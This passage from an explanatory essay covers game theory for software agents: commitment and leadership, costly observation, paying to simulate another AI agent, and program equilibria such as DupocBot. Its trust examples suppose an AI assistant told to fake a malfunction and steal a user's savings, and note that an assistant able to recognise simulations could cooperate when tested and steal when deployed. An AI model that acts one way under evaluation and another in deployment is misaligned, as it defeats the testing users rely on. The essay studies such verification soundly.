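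Nobody can lead in such a game if leading would mean choosing less than in simultaneous play. For example, if two donors fund the same project, one might want to commit to giving little so that the other gives more. But once the other has given more, the first donor wants to add to its own gift. The other foresees this and does not give extra. Romano and Yildirim prove that the simultaneous-play outcome is the only equilibrium outcome exactly when neither player would choose more as leader than in simultaneous play.

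A firm can lead when it gains by choosing a large quantity, because it cannot undo what it has already produced. If two firms sell competing goods, either firm can end up leading fully, there can be no leader, or one firm can lead only partly because the other also produces a lot early. If the firms are similar and their goods are complements, so that more of one raises demand for the other, one firm always leads fully, although each would rather follow.

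The press-or-hold game fits this pattern if pressing means flooding the market and standing means keeping one's own sales high, since both sellers can raise their sales later but not reduce them. If Row starts by pressing and Column by yielding, neither wants to raise sales further, so Row gets 5 and Column gets 2. If Row starts by holding, they end at hold-stand whether Column started by yielding or standing. If Row starts by pressing and Column by standing, neither can back down, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 1. Press-yield and hold-stand are therefore both equilibria. Column can keep Row from pressing if Row expects it to stand from the start, but Column then risks getting 1 instead of 2 if Row presses anyway.

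Who leads can depend on whether players can add to their earlier choices. Romano and Yildirim consider two parties that spend money to influence a decision, where each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose winning is worth 4 to one party and 3 to the other. By their formulas, the party with more at stake spends about 0.98 if both move simultaneously and 1.33 if it leads. The other party spends about 0.73 if both move simultaneously but only 0.56 if it leads. If both can add to their spending, only the party with more at stake can lead, because the other cannot commit to spending less. Earlier work that they cite found that the party with less at stake leads if each can spend only once and must announce when. Both parties gain from that order, as Hamilton and Slutsky's condition requires, because both spend less than in simultaneous play.

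In Romano and Yildirim's model, adding more periods changes nothing as long as acting early costs no more than acting late. If acting early costs even slightly more, partial leadership disappears, and either one player leads with a large early amount while the other waits, or both wait and choose simultaneously at the end.

### When players are unsure who can see whom

In all these models, both players know what each can observe. Owners of software agents may not know this. Row may be unsure whether Column has obtained its code, and Column may be unsure whether Row suspects that it has. Game theorists have generally held that timing matters only through what players learn. *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* traces this view to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1947 dismissed the order of moves in time as irrelevant and considered only the order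 of information. *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2022) shows that timing can matter by itself when players are unsure who can observe whom.

In Penta and Zuazo-Garin's model, both players know the payoffs. Row sees Column's action, Column sees Row's, or neither sees the other's. Each player has a belief about which of these is true, about what the other believes, and so on without end. Penta and Zuazo-Garin ask what follows from "rationality and common belief in rationality", which means that each player does what is best given some belief about the other, believes that the other does so too, believes that the other believes this, and so on. Unlike Nash equilibrium, this assumption does not require anyone's expectations to be correct. A player that sees the other's action plays a best response to it.

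Suppose two agents must use the same message format, A or B, in order to trade. Row prefers A and Column prefers B:

| | Column uses A | Column uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row uses A | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to use format A, and also for both to use format B. If it were common knowledge that neither agent could see the other's choice, rationality and common belief in rationality would rule out neither format, since each is the best reply to some guess about what the other agent will choose.

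Now suppose everyone knows that Row chooses first and so cannot see Column's choice. Column cannot see Row's choice either, and both know this, but Column thinks Row believes that Column can see it. A Row with that belief would use A, as any visible leader would, so Column uses A. If Row knows that Column reasons this way, Row also uses A, although it knows that Column cannot see its choice. If Column believes that Row knows this, Column again uses A, and the argument repeats. Both agents can know that Row's choice is hidden, know that the other knows it, and so on through any finite number of layers, and a doubt at the next layer can still lead both to A. No such chain leads to B, because it would have to start from a case in which Row sees Column's choice, and everyone knows this is impossible when Row chooses first.

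An agent can therefore gain the leader's advantage because everyone knows it moved earlier, even if nobody saw the move. Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that this happens for almost all possible beliefs, meaning that where beliefs leave the outcome open, an arbitrarily small change in them settles it in Row's favour. A change counts as small if it affects only very remote layers of belief, so the theorem does not show that real players' beliefs are likely to settle the matter. In a simpler case, Row thinks Column is more likely than not to see its choice. Row then uses A, even if it expects Column to use B when Column cannot see the choice, because A yields more than 2 on average and B yields exactly 2.

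Experiments with people fit the prediction. The 2021 working-paper version cites results that Russell Cooper and colleagues published in 1993 for a game of this kind. When both sides chose simultaneously, 62 per cent of row players and 65 per cent of column players chose the action for their own favourite equilibrium. When row players chose first but column players could not see the choice, the figures were 88 and 30 per cent. With random pairing, this would raise the share of pairs that reach the row player's favourite from about 22 to about 62 per cent. Penta and Zuazo-Garin claim only that people may behave as if they worked through the layers of belief. People may instead take the order of moves as a hint about which equilibrium to choose. If agents behave similarly, an owner could gain by proving when it fixed its agent's program, without showing the program to anyone.

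The conclusions depend on the game and on which players might see the other's action. In the table below, a player's leader outcome is the one it would bring about if the other player were certain to see its action. The last column describes players who do not see the other's action.

| Who might see whom | Games covered | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| Either might see the other | Both players have the same leader outcome | Both play that outcome |
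| Either might see the other | Both prefer every pure equilibrium to every other outcome, and are indifferent among the other outcomes | Each plays its part in one of the two leader outcomes, but not necessarily the same one |
| Everyone knows that Row cannot see Column | Row's leader outcome is also an equilibrium of simultaneous play | Both play that outcome |

All three conclusions hold for almost all beliefs in the same technical sense. They also require that each action has a single best response, and that a leader is never indifferent between two of its actions once the other agent has responded.

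Both players have the same leader outcome in games where their payoffs are identical, and in games where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is an equilibrium in pure strategies. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, so the result does not cover it. Suppose instead that two agents get 2 each for using format A and 1 each for using format B. In the timing model without announcements, van Damme and Hurkens found that both agents might still commit to B immediately, because each expects the other to do so and believes that waiting risks a mismatch. Doubt about who can see whom rules out this outcome for almost all beliefs the agents could hold.

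In the original format game, the agents disagree about which format is better. If either agent might see the other's choice, the theory rules out neither format, because each is part of a leader outcome. It would rule out a third format that gave each agent a payoff of only 1. Row gains a clear advantage only if everyone knows that Row cannot see Column's choice.

This is compatible with Bagwell's finding that slight reading errors can destroy the leader's advantage, because the two models differ in what the follower can observe. In Bagwell's model, any reading can follow any action, so Column can dismiss a surprising reading as an error. In Penta and Zuazo-Garin's, Column either sees Row's true action or sees nothing, and it knows which. Since Column cannot dismiss what it sees, a visible Row would certainly lead, and the chain of reasoning starts from there.

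The results also differ in which games they cover. In the format game, both using A is already an equilibrium of simultaneous play, so it remains an equilibrium with Bagwell's errors, but so does both using B. In the press-or-hold game, Row pressing and Column yielding is not an equilibrium of simultaneous play, because Row would rather hold when it is unobserved. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's result about the earlier mover therefore does not cover this game, and Row gains nothing merely because everyone knows that it moves first. Row still presses only if it thinks Column is more likely than not to look, whatever each believes about the other's beliefs.

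## What changes when one agent can pay to simulate the other?

So far, Column has read Row's program without using any resources. In practice, reading code takes programmers' time, and simulation (running a copy of another agent to see what it will do) takes computing power. Column therefore has to decide whether inspecting Row is worth the resources it takes.

Suppose Column can pay *c* points to find out whether Row's program presses or holds, and Row does not learn whether Column has paid. Then there is no equilibrium in which Row always presses. If Row always pressed, Column would know this without looking, so it would yield without paying, and Row would do better to hold. This is the same argument as Bagwell's, except that Column has to pay to read Row's program instead of sometimes misreading it.

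But Row's owner can also draw the program at random and in private. Let *p* be the probability that the program presses. If Column looks, it yields to a press and stands against a hold, which gives it 4 − 2*p* − *c* on average. If it does not look, it averages 3 − *p* by yielding and 4 − 3*p* by standing. Ignoring the price, looking is therefore worth 1 − *p* more than yielding blindly and *p* more than standing blindly. Column will pay only if *c* is at most the smaller of these two gains, which is never more than one half. If the price is above one half, Column never looks, and the outcome is that Row holds and Column stands.

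At any positive price below one half, there is an equilibrium in which Row presses with probability 1 − *c*, and Column looks half the time and otherwise yields. Row gets 5 by pressing, because Column yields whether or not it looks. Row also averages 5 by holding, since it gets 4 when Column looks and 6 when it does not. Column averages 2 + *c*. At a price of 0.1, the game has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Row presses | Column looks | When it does not look, Column | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
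|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and stand | never | never | stands | 4 | 4 |
| Low-commitment | 10% | half the time | stands | 4 | 3.7 |
| High-commitment | 90% | half the time | yields | 5 | 2.1 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, Row keeps its full advantage when simulation has a price, whereas reading errors reduce that advantage slightly. Column does better in this equilibrium as the price rises, because Row holds more often at higher prices. Hold and stand remains an equilibrium at every positive price, since a Column that is sure Row will hold gains nothing by paying to check.

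*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) shows that in games with finitely many actions, the leader loses its entire advantage in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however low the price of observing. If the price is low enough, a mixed equilibrium preserves the full advantage. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that it makes no difference if Column decides whether to look before Row chooses its program, as long as Row does not find out what Column decided.

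Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested this on people in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary, leaders kept their advantage when the cost of observing was low and lost it when the cost was high. That agrees with the theory, but a high cost would also deter followers who had never thought about equilibrium probabilities.

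Deployment mistakes help Row here, as they did with reading errors. Suppose Row's owner deploys the wrong program with probability *t*, where *t* is greater than *c* but less than one half. Whatever Column thinks the owner intended, looking is worth at least *t*, so Column always looks. The owner then does best to aim for pressing, so hold and stand is no longer an equilibrium, and Row averages 5 − *t*.

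### When the leader chooses an amount

Row is willing to randomise because pressing and holding give it the same payoff. A leader that chooses an amount, such as how much to spend, often has a single best choice and so cannot credibly randomise. Morgan and Várdy (2005) work out the consequences for contests in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*. In a contest, two sides spend money or effort to win a prize, and each side's chance of winning depends on both amounts. Here, the second side can pay to see what the first has spent.

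In their model, the leader's payoff is a strictly concave function of its spending (a curve that bends downwards throughout, with one peak), whether or not the follower looks and responds. A weighted average of two such functions is also strictly concave, so the leader has exactly one best amount to spend, whatever the chance that the follower looks. The follower can work out this amount without looking, so it never pays to look. The leader's advantage therefore disappears at any positive price, and no mixed equilibrium preserves it.

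The spending contest from the previous section, in which winning is worth 4 to one party and 3 to the other, illustrates the size of the loss. If the party with more at stake leads and looking is free, it averages 1.33 after its spending. If looking costs anything, it averages 1.31, the same as in simultaneous play. The other party gains more than the leader loses, with its average rising from 0.33 to 0.55. Morgan and Várdy get the same result if each side can choose which of two periods to spend in. Their later paper, *The Fragility of Commitment*, extends it to standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price, including the kind of market where the theory of leadership began.

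The leader keeps its full advantage if the follower can pay a low enough price to see the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself. Morgan and Várdy call this a tournament and give the example of a long jumper who sees how far a rival has jumped but not how hard the rival tried. The distance depends partly on luck, so a jumper who has correctly worked out the rival's effort still learns something by looking and has a reason to pay. For two agents preparing rival bids, a record of the computing time spent would show effort, and a copy of the finished bid would show the result.

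In these models, an agent observes the other's choice perfectly or not at all, but an agent that simulates another can usually choose how many runs to pay for. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower buys as much precision as it wants, though perfect precision is prohibitively expensive. With some probability the follower receives the leader's true choice, and otherwise it receives a random report that it cannot tell from a true one. Pelosse finds a mixed equilibrium in which a leader who is the favourite to win does even better than with free and perfect observation. The finer choice of precision may not fully explain why this result differs from Morgan and Várdy's, because Pelosse's leader can also hand its choice to a randomising device run by a trusted party, and theirs cannot.

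### Simulation as an extra action

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) develops the theory of games in which one AI agent can pay to see what another will do. It starts from any two-player game and gives one player, the simulator, an extra action, which is to pay *c*, learn what the other agent will actually do, and play a best response. In the press-or-hold game, Column can now yield, stand or simulate. If it simulates, it gets 2 − *c* when Row presses and 4 − *c* when Row holds.

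The simulated agent is the leader and the simulator is the follower, but there is a leader only if the follower chooses to simulate. The model assumes that simulation never errs, that only one side can simulate, and that the simulated agent either cannot tell it is being simulated or cannot react to this.

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulating as the simulator's average payoff when it can choose its best response to each of the other agent's actions, minus the most it could get by choosing a single action knowing only the odds. For Column, this is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, as calculated above. The simulator always simulates if this value is greater than the price, and never does if it is smaller. So in any equilibrium where it simulates only some of the time, the value equals the price, which is why Row presses with probability 1 − *c*.

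If the price is negative, so that the simulator is paid to simulate, it always does so. The simulated agent then becomes an ordinary leader that commits to a single action. Row presses and gets 5, and the outcome where Row holds and Column stands, which gives Row 4, is no longer an equilibrium. A price of zero does not guarantee this, because a Column that is sure Row will hold has no reason to look. Row's owner might therefore want to subsidise simulation. But Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that a subsidy would work in practice, because the simulator would be tempted to do a sloppy analysis and keep some of the money.

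At a high enough price, nobody simulates and the game has the same equilibria as it would without simulation. The 2023 paper proves that this happens whenever the price exceeds the gap between the simulator's highest possible payoff and its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. For Column the gap is 4 − 2 = 2, although simulation already stops being worthwhile at a price of one half.

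Column simulates half the time at every price between zero and one half, because its rate of simulation has to keep Row indifferent between pressing and holding, and Row does not pay the price. Row holds 40 per cent of the time at a price of 0.4 but only 1 per cent of the time at a price of 0.01. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every simulation game, between a finite number of threshold prices, an equilibrium can continue with the simulator's probabilities unchanged while the simulated agent's probabilities change linearly with the price.

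Their analysis also gives a quick way to find the rate of simulation when the price is low. Typically, the simulated agent mostly plays one action and occasionally deviates to another, hoping that the simulator will not simulate it. Let *G* be what it gains by deviating if it is not simulated, and *L* what it loses if it is. The rate of simulation that leaves it indifferent between the two actions is *G*/(*G* + *L*), which rises with *G* and falls with *L*. When Row holds instead of pressing, it gains one point if Column does not simulate and loses one if Column does, so the rate is one half.

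An equilibrium of the original game survives alongside any new ones exactly when the price of simulation is at least as high as the value of information in that equilibrium. This value is zero in a pure-strategy equilibrium, so every pure equilibrium, including hold and stand, survives unless someone subsidises simulation.

### Buying trust

In the press-or-hold game, a Row that Column can simulate gains at Column's expense. Simulation can also help both sides, as in the main example of the 2023 paper. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble's assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the two share equally. But Bobble could have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out which it will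 do. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would be too likely to defect. With it, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts Bobble without simulating the rest of the time.

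Each figure is the rate at which the other player is indifferent between its options. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would defect, so if Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, it saves her $7,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six. The quick formula gives the same result, since defecting gains Bobble $125,000 or loses it $25,000, and 125/150 is five sixths, the rate at which Alice simulates. On average, Alice makes $16,250 ($25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000) and Bobble makes $25,000. Both would get nothing if Alice walked out.

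The same calculation works for any price up to $20,000, at which point Alice's profit reaches zero. If the price falls from $15,000 to $2,000, she still simulates five times out of six, but Bobble defects 2 per cent of the time instead of 15, and her average profit rises from $6,250 to $22,500. In both games, cheaper simulation makes the simulated agent take its main action more often. This helps Alice, who wants Bobble to cooperate more often, but in the high-commitment equilibrium it hurts Column, who does not want Row to press more often. Once the price is low enough for the equilibrium to exist, lowering it further does not change Bobble's or Row's payoff.

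Giving Alice access to the code does not guarantee this outcome. In other equilibria, Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time and Alice walks out without simulating it. Bobble cooperates so rarely in these cases that simulating it would cost Alice more than she could expect to gain.

The benefit extends well beyond this example. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one where, if the simulated agent can commit to a single action that the other sees, both players do better than in any Nash equilibrium. They prove that if simulation is cheap enough, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium without it. The proof assumes that the simulated agent is indifferent among the simulator's best responses whenever an action has several. The press-or-hold game is not a generalised trust game, because Column gets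 2 when Row leads but 4 when nobody does.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant cannot recognise a simulation. If it could, it would cooperate when simulated and steal the real money, so Alice would learn nothing by testing it and would walk out. Kovařík and colleagues expect that making simulations indistinguishable from reality may become harder as agents grow more capable and the situations more complicated.

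### Foreseeing the action or only the odds

Alice's programmer finds out exactly what the assistant will do, even if it chooses at random. This requires access to the assistant's random numbers, for instance through the seed. Without that access, the programmer can learn only the probability of each action. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues call the first case pure-strategy simulation and the second mixed-strategy simulation.

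Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference between pure-strategy and mixed-strategy simulation. If Bob sends a robot that plays each move a third of the time, pure-strategy simulation lets Alice win every round, while mixed-strategy simulation gives her no useful information. But if Bob picks at random among a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper, and one that always plays scissors, both kinds of simulation reveal the move. Bob's randomness can therefore stay hidden from Alice's simulation only if it happens inside the robot.

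Learning only the odds can destroy the trust that exact prediction would have bought. In the 2024 paper's basic trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. The payoffs are again in thousands of dollars:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Simulation costs Alice 2. If it reveals Bob's exact action, the method used for Bobble gives an equilibrium in which Bob defects 2 per cent of the time and Alice simulates 80 per cent of the time. Alice then averages 17.6 and Bob averages 20.

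Now suppose that simulation reveals only the probability that Bob's robot will cooperate, and that Bob is about to send one that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. If Alice simulates it, she will still trust it, because she expects to make money. If the robot cooperates with probability *r*, Alice averages 20*r* − 100(1 − *r*) = 120*r* − 100 by trusting it. This is zero when *r* = 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent, so Bob can lower the rate to that point and keep her trust.

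At that rate, Alice cannot recover the 2 she paid for the simulation. She would need a robot that cooperates at least 85 per cent of the time (102/120). But Bob knows that once she has paid, the money is gone whatever she does, so she will trust any robot that offers her a profit from then on. She foresees this and never simulates. Bob then has no reason to cooperate at all, and the only equilibrium is for Alice to walk out. The ability to buy exact knowledge of the robot's odds of cooperating is useless to both of them in this game, however small the price.

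The press-or-hold game has the same problem. Any program that presses more than half the time is worse for Row than one that presses exactly half the time, because Column would yield to either after reading it, and pressing less pays Row more. So Row never presses more than half the time. Against such a program, standing is always a best response for Column, so Column gains nothing by paying for a reading, and Row holds. The outcome is hold and stand. (As in the 2024 paper, this calculation assumes that a simulator breaks ties in the simulated agent's favour.)

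Row's payoff therefore depends on the price of a reading as well as on what the reading reveals:

| What Column can learn | Free, and Column always looks | At a positive price below one half |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Row gets 5 | Row gets 5 or 4, depending on the equilibrium |
| Only the odds | Row gets 5.5 | Row gets 4 |

Hidden randomness gives Row its highest payoff when Column always reads the odds, but it eliminates Row's advantage when Column has to pay to simulate Row. Row's owner could then gain by removing the program's random number generator or publishing its seed, and privately drawing among fixed programs instead. That would restore the equilibrium in which Row gets 5.

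### How partial trust restores the incentive to look

Simulation that reveals only the odds fails in the trust game because Bob can leave Alice with no profit. He cannot do this if she has a good alternative to trusting him fully. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues add an option to trust Bob partially, which he cannot distinguish from full trust. For example, Alice could secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks.

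| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice now averages 120*r* − 100 from full trust and 10*r* − 25(1 − *r*) = 35*r* − 25 from partial trust. The two are equal when *r* = 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. If the robot cooperates less often than that, Alice, having read its odds, switches to partial trust, and Bob's average drops from 29.4 to about 11.8. Bob therefore lowers the rate no further than 88.2 per cent. At this rate Alice averages 5.9 before paying for the simulation, so a simulation costing 2 is worthwhile.

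In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2 per cent robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot, then trusts fully or walks out depending on what she finds, and otherwise gives partial trust without looking. Each player's odds leave the other indifferent between their options. If the price of simulation is 2, Bob sends the defecting robot 8 per cent of the time, because simulating saves Alice 25 whenever he does. Alice simulates 9 times out of 29, or about 31 per cent. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, while both would get nothing without simulation.

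Alice makes a profit, but much less than the 17.6 she averaged with exact prediction in the basic game. Partial trust works here because it gives Bob enough to keep him honest but gives him less than full trust would. The paper proves a similar result for a wider class of games in which the simulator can vary its level of trust. In those games, simulation makes it profitable to use the second-highest level. The paper also finds that simulation helps in some games that combine problems of trust and coordination. But this kind of simulation never helps when the simulated agent sees the simulator's action before choosing its own. If Bob's robot could tell partial trust from full trust, it could use different odds for each, and partial trust would no longer protect Alice.

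### Who benefits from simulation

Outside trust games, exact prediction can help one side, both or neither. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation never hurts the simulator and never helps the simulated agent. In matching pennies, a player who can simulate the other for less than a point always does so and wins every round. In other games, simulation can leave the simulator worse off even when it is free and voluntary.

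When the agents mainly need to coordinate, the effect of simulation depends on what they would have done without it. In the format game from the previous section, Column gets 4 if both agents use B and 2 if both use A. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents randomise and average 1.33 each because their formats often don't match. If someone subsidises Column to simulate Row, Row leads and both use A. Not counting the subsidy, Column loses 2 points if both agents would otherwise have used B, but gains 0.67 if they would have randomised.

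Exact prediction can hurt both agents when their cooperation depends on one of them keeping a secret. In an example from the 2023 paper, two partners in a start-up would each make 100, and one would protect its share with a random four-letter password. The other would not risk guessing, since a wrong guess means jail. But if it could cheaply simulate its partner's choice of password, it would steal the money. The partner would foresee this and refuse to join, so both would lose the venture. A simulation that revealed only the probability of each choice would show only that the password was random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in some games where privacy matters, this weaker kind of simulation is better for the two players together.

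An intermediate price for simulation can also be best. The 2023 paper constructs a game whose outcome is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates, and unfair to the simulated agent if the simulator always does. Either agent can refuse to play, so both profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive to use.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can determine, for every game, which of these cases applies. For exact prediction, the 2023 paper shows that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. For simulation that reveals only the odds, the 2024 paper shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that improves on the original game, whether for both players, for one of them or in total.

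These results concern the worst case in large games, but one can solve games as small as the ones above by hand. Exact prediction is also easy to analyse in large games if the price is low and the payoffs are generic, with no ties or other coincidences. Each player then uses at most two actions in any equilibrium, and a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of possible outcomes. With ties, finding them can be as hard as solving any two-player game. Simulation that reveals only the odds is harder to analyse, because the simulated agent can choose among infinitely many programs, one for each set of odds. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show how to reduce this to a finite game, but the finite game may be exponentially larger than the original.

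## What happens to the roles when both agents read each other at once?

So far, only one agent has read the other's program. Now suppose the owners of Row and Column each submit a program at the same time, and each program receives the other's full text before it acts. Each program is then fixed in advance and open to inspection, like a leader's, and can respond to what it reads, like a follower's.

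The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this arrangement, the program game, in 2004. The players are the owners, who choose programs instead of actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither owner could gain by changing only their own program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that such games could describe the owners of AI agents, contracts that run as software, or language models acting on human-written prompts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in this setting. Conditional commitments are older than software, though. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that a legal contract commits each party on condition that the other is committed too.

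The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. So in ordinary play both defect and get 0, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Suppose instead that both owners submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate. An owner who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even if the two agents meet only once.

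### Which outcomes can be equilibria

Tennenholtz's general result is a folk theorem, economists' term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. As Cooper and colleagues state the theorem, a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach it by choosing their strategies independently and it gives each player at least its security level, which is the payoff that player can guarantee itself. The proof generalises the trick with copies. Each program plays its part in the intended outcome if the other program has the agreed text, and otherwise holds the other player down to its security level.

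In the press-or-hold game, Row's security level is 4. Row always gets at least 4 by holding, and Column can keep it to 4 by standing. Column's security level is 2, because yielding always gets it at least 2 and Row can keep it to 2 by pressing. Press-stand, which pays 3 and 1, falls below both levels. The other three outcomes can all be program equilibria:

| Outcome | Row's program | Column's program | Payoffs |
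|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and stand | Always holds | Always stands | 4, 4 |
| Press and yield | Always presses | Yields if Row's program always presses, otherwise stands | 5, 2 |
| Hold and yield | Holds if Column's program always yields, otherwise presses | Always yields | 6, 3 |

Row leads in the ordinary sense when it presses and Column yields, because Row's program ignores Column's and Column's adapts to Row's. Row does even better if it holds while Column yields. Column would get 4 by standing against a holding Row, but Row's program would press if Column's owner submitted one that stood. Row can get 6 by making its action depend on Column's program, compared with 5.5 by committing to the best fixed odds.

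Neither the timing nor what each agent can see determines which of these outcomes occurs. Row's owner wants Row to hold and Column to yield, while Column's owner wants Row to hold and Column to stand. Each owner has a program that would be the right choice if the other owner expected it, so which agent leads depends on which equilibrium the owners expect. If each owner submits the program for its own favourite outcome, Row's program finds that Column's does not always yield. Row then presses while Column stands, and both get their lowest payoffs.

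The owners could also settle on press and yield, which is an equilibrium even though it gives each of them one point less than hold and yield. Random choices widen the range of outcomes further. If Row holds and Column yields half the time, Row averages 5, the same as when it leads with a press, and Column averages 3.5 instead of 2.

### Programs that respond to behaviour instead of text

Comparing texts is a fragile way to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues note that if two communities write slightly different versions of the copy-matching program, the versions will defect against each other. Owners would do better with programs that respond to what the other program does, however it is written. But if each program tries to work out the other's action before choosing its own, the reasoning may never end. It may also fail to determine what the agents do. Glass (2026) observes in *The Open-Strategy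 Dictator Game* that if two agents each share only with those who would share with them, mutual sharing and mutual refusal are both consistent. Glass also mentions an open tournament in 2013 in which the three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

One solution is to search for a proof and give up after a set length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program checks whether any string of up to *k* characters is a valid proof. With a limit of ten characters, it cannot even prove that an opponent written to defect will always do so, but a limit of a billion is ample. I follow Duclaux and colleagues in calling the program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

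 DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because a valid proof of cooperation guarantees cooperation.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough. Their search looks circular, since each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. But it succeeds because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which Critch adapted to proofs of limited length. In the adapted version, if a proof system can show that a short proof of some statement would make the statement true, then for large enough limits the statement has a short proof. "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" is such a statement, because if a short proof existed, DupocBot would find it and cooperate. So the proof exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

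DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in the proof-checking language Lean.

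Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, as Cooper and colleagues point out, but another agent can still run the network. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating and the chain ends. With *ε* at 5 per cent, the chain averages 19 simulations. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an owner who submits a program that always defects against this program gets 3 points 5 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.15 instead of 2.

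Simulation can also let Row lead. Suppose Column's program yields without simulating 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it simulates Row's program, yielding if Row presses and standing if Row holds. Row gets a payoff of 5 by always pressing and averages 4.1 by always holding, so it presses.

Hold and yield is slightly harder to sustain. Suppose Row's program holds outright 5 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates Column's program, pressing if the simulated Column stands. If Column's program occasionally stands at random, it will usually do so in only one of the two runs, simulated or real. Column gains a point when it stands only in the real run and loses a point when it stands only in the simulation. The loss is slightly less frequent because Row does not always simulate. Column does best by standing about 1.3 per cent of the time. This gains it only about 0.0003 points, but that is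 enough to prevent an exact equilibrium.

With more than two players, separate random draws can let one player gain by defecting. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get ten gold pieces each if all cooperate. A pirate can instead defect to take 14, or hire a lawyer, and if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets nine. Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the other two then sees a defection in its simulation three quarters of the time. Because their draws are separate, if they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only nine times out of sixteen. The first pirate averages more than ten pieces whether the others respond with lawyers or by defecting themselves.

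Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so they run fewer levels and the process ends. The programs can then sustain any payoffs that give every player more than its security level, including those from hold and yield. Their theorem does not cover press and yield, which leaves Column exactly at its security level, but the simple pair of programs above achieves that outcome. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation-based programs cannot reach everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows without shared random numbers.

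### Watching the same simulation

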